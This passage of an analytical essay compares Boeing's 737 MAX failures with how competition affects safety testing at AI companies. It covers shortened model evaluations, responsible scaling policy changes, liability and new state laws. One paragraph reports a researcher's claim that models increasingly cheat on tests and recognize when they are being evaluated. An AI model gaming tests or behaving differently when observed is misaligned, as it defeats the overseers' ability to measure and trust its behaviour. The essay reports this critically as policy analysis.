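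Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions within days of the crash, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they began to ask about it.

In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

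A rough calculation suggests why letting the MAX keep flying might have seemed tolerable. If Boeing delivered the 3,600 aircraft it had on order in 2017 and each flew for 30 years, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes would mean one for every 7,200 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 300 aircraft flying for three months would add up to only 75 such years, so the risk of a crash in that time would be about 1%. But this calculation spreads the risk evenly over decades, and one aircraft had already crashed within 17 months of the MAX entering service, so the FAA's estimate was probably much too low.

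On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The left sensor failed just after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. This crew knew about the cutoff switches and used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabilizer by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

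Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed MCAS and traced the sensor's failure to electrical faults from the factory. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed about MCAS but thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. It objected that the Ethiopians had said too little about the crew, who left the engines at take-off power and could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's accident investigators also criticized the crew's actions and coordination.

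These objections complicate the account of the second crash but do little to excuse the design. Boeing chose to rely on every crew to respond quickly and correctly, even with a dozen other warnings sounding. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, and both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000.

### Grounding, reform and prosecution

China, the European Union and Canada stopped MAX flights before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The FAA lifted its ban 20 months later, in November 2020. By then MCAS compared both sensors, activated only once for each high reading, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the column. Boeing had also dropped its opposition to simulator training.

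In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The Act kept delegated certification, in which manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA approves each of these employees, and managers who pressure them can face fines.

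The criminal case has been much less decisive. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer prosecution in a settlement worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two employees, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. No senior executive faced charges.

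The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reported. O'Connor approved the dismissal that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, but he said the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

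Victims' families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the families could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that the law on victims' rights did not let the court review the merits of the dismissal. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), published in The Volokh Conspiracy, the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In April the families asked the full court to reconsider, according to Chiem's *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (2026).

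### Does the Overview get Boeing right?

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rivalry with Airbus produced the MAX and that the crashes killed 346 people. They are also right to call pilot training "inadequate", although the word suggests an oversight, and Boeing had worked for years to keep the training short.

Their explanation of MCAS is less precise. The immediate reason for introducing it was the way an old airframe handled with large new engines, not the rivalry and time pressure they cite. Competition mattered earlier, in Boeing's decision to keep that airframe. "Inadequate testing" is also only half right. Boeing should have analysed the stronger MCAS again, but it already had a test result that should have worried it.

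The Overview leaves out the single sensor, the concealment from the FAA and delegated certification. The last two omissions are serious because the paper recommends regulation. The FAA already regulated Boeing and had the power to keep the MAX on the ground, but it approved the aircraft without understanding how MCAS worked.

### Speed or the cost of training?

The MAX took five years and nine months from its launch in August 2011 to its first passenger flight in May 2017. Airbus took about five years and one month with the A320neo, which entered service in January 2016. Boeing therefore took about eight months longer than Airbus for a similar job, and its schedule was nothing like the Pinto's compressed one.

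Boeing employees were still under pressure to work quickly. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing rewarded Teal with stock options after the first flight for keeping to schedule. In 2012 it also cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics, but it did so to save money. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory, warned in 2018 that rushed production was endangering quality. He was warning about how Boeing built the aircraft, not how it designed MCAS, so his warning is relevant to the crashes mainly if Ethiopia's investigators were right about the electrical faults.

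Speed mattered most in 2011, when developing a new aircraft would have left Boeing without a competitor to the A320neo until near the end of the decade. After that, the promise of cheap training explains more of Boeing's decisions than speed does. It gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, keep it out of the manual and reject the computed airspeed reading. Boeing could have compared the two sensors without new hardware, and there is little sign that it lacked the time.

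Boeing's promise that 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the MAX was also a response to competition. A320 pilots could move to the A320neo without a long course, so a MAX that required simulator sessions would have been harder to sell. Competition is therefore easier to blame for the MAX than for the Pinto's missing shield, though it was mainly competition over what the aircraft would cost airlines.

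It was still a bad bargain for Boeing, which by January 2020 put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion. Risking that much to avoid $391 million in rebates to Southwest would have made financial sense only if doing so raised the chance of disaster by less than about two percentage points. Other airlines also valued the cheap training, so the true threshold was higher, but Boeing's managers probably thought the added risk was far below it.

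Boeing also had the money to be more careful. From 2013 to 2019 it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, together about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Former employees told the House committee that financial goals had displaced engineering after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The company's previous airliner, the 787, was a new design, yet the NTSB found similar faults in its certification after battery fires grounded it in 2013. The FAA had overseen the certification poorly, and Boeing employees performing FAA duties had missed critical weaknesses.

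Airbus was competing with Boeing for the same customers. Its A320neo reached the market 16 months before the 737 MAX and has had no comparable pair of crashes. Airbus had an easier starting point, because the A320 was some 20 years newer than the 737 and stood higher off the ground, with more room for large engines. Competition put pressure on both companies, but Boeing was also working with a 1960s airframe and had promised that pilots would hardly notice the difference from earlier 737s.

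## How far do the two cases carry over to AI companies?

Cost mattered more than speed at Ford and Boeing, but the complaints about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are mostly about speed. If those complaints are accurate, AI companies are more like the two firms in the example, which skip testing to release first, than Ford and Boeing were.

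### Has competition cut safety work?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to assess new models (summarized in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the new schedule reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Better tools might explain some of the reduction in time, but the Financial Times also reported that the testing had become less thorough. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

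Testers were still complaining in July 2026, when some told Axios that they now got days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Outside testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits.

Lawsuits make a more specific allegation about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The family of Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch to compete with Google, making proper safety testing impossible (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The family's lawyer told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for the mother of another user who died by suicide, makes the same allegation and also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team. Families' cases against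 OpenAI were still before a San Francisco court on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

If the allegation is true, it is better evidence of a safety race than anything in the Pinto's history, because the date of a rival's launch determined how long the tests lasted. It is less clear that the lost weeks of testing caused the deaths. The Carrier complaint itself says that ChatGPT gave Alice Carrier appropriate answers throughout 2024, including the months after GPT-4o's release, and that the answers became harmful after later updates made the model more agreeable and more personal. The complaint attributes those updates to OpenAI's wish to keep users talking, a commercial motive that doesn't depend on releasing first.

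Anthropic has put the effect of competition into its published rules. It had promised to pause development if it could not keep a model's risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay its most capable models in two situations:

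- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone.
- If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which competition damages safety. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It argues that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may be right, but it also fits the Overview's prediction that even companies that want to take care would give in to the pressure.

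Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to competition, but also to finding it much harder than expected to tell when a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company revising such a policy is learning if it is responding to new safety information, and normalizing deviance if it is responding to competitors. Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds, so this test doesn't settle whether its revision was learning or normalization of deviance.

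Many experts share the worry described in the Overview. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts. It was a Delphi study, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. Of 24 risks, "competitive dynamics", meaning companies or states racing and so releasing unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures, and about 7% if they took practical ones.

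A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is only about five times Boeing's estimate of what the MAX crisis cost it. The figures are also opinions about the future, so they don't show that companies have cut safety work. When the experts each chose their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

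### Does safety sell in AI?

Some AI companies clearly think that safety sells, whereas Lee Iacocca supposedly said that it doesn't. Barkett and colleagues accept that some developers make talk of safety part of their commercial identity. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first safety policy in 2023. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters that block requests for help with biological weapons.

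Competition can therefore spread a precaution as well as discourage one. But Anthropic described the cost of its existing safeguards as reasonable, and warned that one company might be unable to introduce stricter ones alone. The commercial value of safety weakens the warning from the Pinto and the 737 MAX for precautions that are cheap or visible to customers, but weakens it much less for expensive protection against rare disasters.

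AI companies also differ from Ford in what they ask of government. Ford lobbied for years to delay a fuel-tank standard. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

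Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These appeals show that the companies' leaders recognize the danger, but competition may still be harmful. Both firms in the example do better if both test, so we would expect companies in a safety race to ask for a rule that binds them all. We would also expect this of large companies hoping for rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

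### Faults without a known repair

Ford had identified and priced changes that would have made the Pinto's tank safer, and Boeing could have made MCAS compare two sensors. Nobody has a proven way to fix a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers can reduce particular faults but cannot confirm that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognize when someone is evaluating them.

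Tests can also take too long to be useful. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Ford's crash tests from 1970, by contrast, were still relevant to the Pintos it sold years later.

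Weak tests give firms more reason to skip testing. Suppose testing in the two-firm example reduced the chance of an accident from 10% to 8%, instead of to 1%. Testing would then be worthwhile only if an accident cost the firm more than 1,500, rather than about 333. A slower schedule by itself would also help AI companies less than it would have helped Ford. Another 18 months would have given Ford time to make changes its engineers already understood, whereas AI developers would have to use the time to discover what to change.

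Nobody has yet invented an equivalent for AI of the safety part that Ford left out of the Pinto. This makes AI more dangerous than the analogy suggests, but it also makes the comparison with Ford less fair, because AI companies are not leaving out a fix that exists. Critics should examine the companies' decision to release models without one.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are harder to trace than the ones they studied. Engineers could inspect a rocket seal and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. They think this makes drift more worrying, since people can't correct a problem they can't see. It also makes drift harder to prove. They admit that they have no "smoking gun", and that departures by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies could also result from organizations learning under difficult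 conditions.

They also concede that AI developers discuss their own risks far more openly than Boeing or NASA did at a comparable stage. Boeing played down MCAS to the FAA, while Anthropic's policy requires it to publish regular risk reports that include its reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This difference is important because outsiders can challenge a danger they have read about. But a company can describe a risk accurately and still get used to it. Anthropic also redacts parts of the public reports, and in July 2026 it stopped requiring that all regular staff receive the full version and instead required that at least 200 employees receive it.

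Openness about risks may bring AI companies closer to amoral calculation, because a company that publishes a risk and proceeds anyway cannot later claim ignorance the way Boeing's chief project engineer did. But Anthropic says it weighs the risks against benefits to the world, not against its own profits, so publishing that comparison is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

### Withdrawing a dangerous model

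Ford recalled the Pinto eight years after production began, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after a second crash. AI developers can act much faster with a hosted model, which customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. According to the Carrier complaint, OpenAI said it had reversed an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o about a week after releasing it in April 2025.

Governments can act quickly too. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Hosted models are easy to withdraw, so the warning from the Pinto and the MAX is weaker for them.

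Downloaded models are harder to recall than cars. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can copy them and run the model on their own computers. Ford could write to owners and offer a repair, but nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights. A hosted model could also become impossible to recall if someone stole its weights. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

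Harm can also occur during internal testing, before there is a released product to withdraw.

Recalls and groundings rely on society surviving the first accidents and learning from them. Investigators could establish why two MAX aircraft crashed, and Boeing could change the software before the rest of the fleet flew again. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover, or too little evidence to learn from. If they are right, waiting for an accident before acting would be a much worse policy for AI than it was for aviation.

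### Could liability make companies careful?

AI companies already face lawsuits over more ordinary harms, much as Ford did over Pinto fires. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also counted five new private complaints. In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) seeks court orders rather than damages. If such cases succeed, they could give developers a stronger reason to prevent harms that happen often enough for victims to sue.

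Catastrophes are different because no company could pay for the worst of them, and no commercial insurer can cover human extinction. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so Trout considers the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

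In the two-firm example, testing became worthwhile once a firm had to bear just over a third of the damage. A third of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be about $333 billion, nearly 17 times the limit Trout gives for commercial insurance. The largest technology companies have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they might be able to pay a substantial part of the bill. A smaller developer could go bankrupt and leave victims with most of the loss.

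Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer they jointly own. Each developer would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and the insurer could monitor them all. This might help with large accidents that remain insurable, but the threat of paying afterwards is too weak for anything bigger. That strengthens the Overview's case for rules that apply before release.

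### Who checks the companies?

Even under delegated certification, Boeing needed the FAA's approval before the MAX could carry passengers. AI companies, by contrast, usually write their own safety policies, test their own models and decide whether the results are good enough. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing's self-certification, but self-assessment by AI companies is a weaker check, because even a badly informed FAA could legally withhold approval.

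Outside testers depend on the developers for access. Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side", and he blamed that dependence for short testing periods and limited access. Boeing employees with FAA duties similarly depended on the company whose work they checked.

Governments have begun to require more of AI companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers Illinois's audit requirement. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports the deadlines under a voluntary White House accord.

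| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
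| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies by 31 December |

These measures would give outsiders more information than they had about MCAS. But none of the requirements in the table makes a developer get a licence before release. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about the same as the rebate Boeing promised Southwest on each MAX. The White House accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If the companies choose and pay those auditors, the auditors may face the same conflict of interest that Boeing's employees did.

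The federal government has more power in practice than the table suggests, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed. A June 2026 executive order also called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the result amounts to a licensing system. Such a system could stop a dangerous release, but without published standards, developers would struggle to know what they had to prove.

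Competitors could also agree to be more careful, but antitrust law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work.

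The subscribers object to a private agreement, not to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Ford and Boeing could rely on federal standards to bind their competitors too, so they did not need to negotiate an agreement with them. AI companies have no comparable federal safety standard, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit may discourage them from making the kind of agreement that would allow both firms in the example to test.
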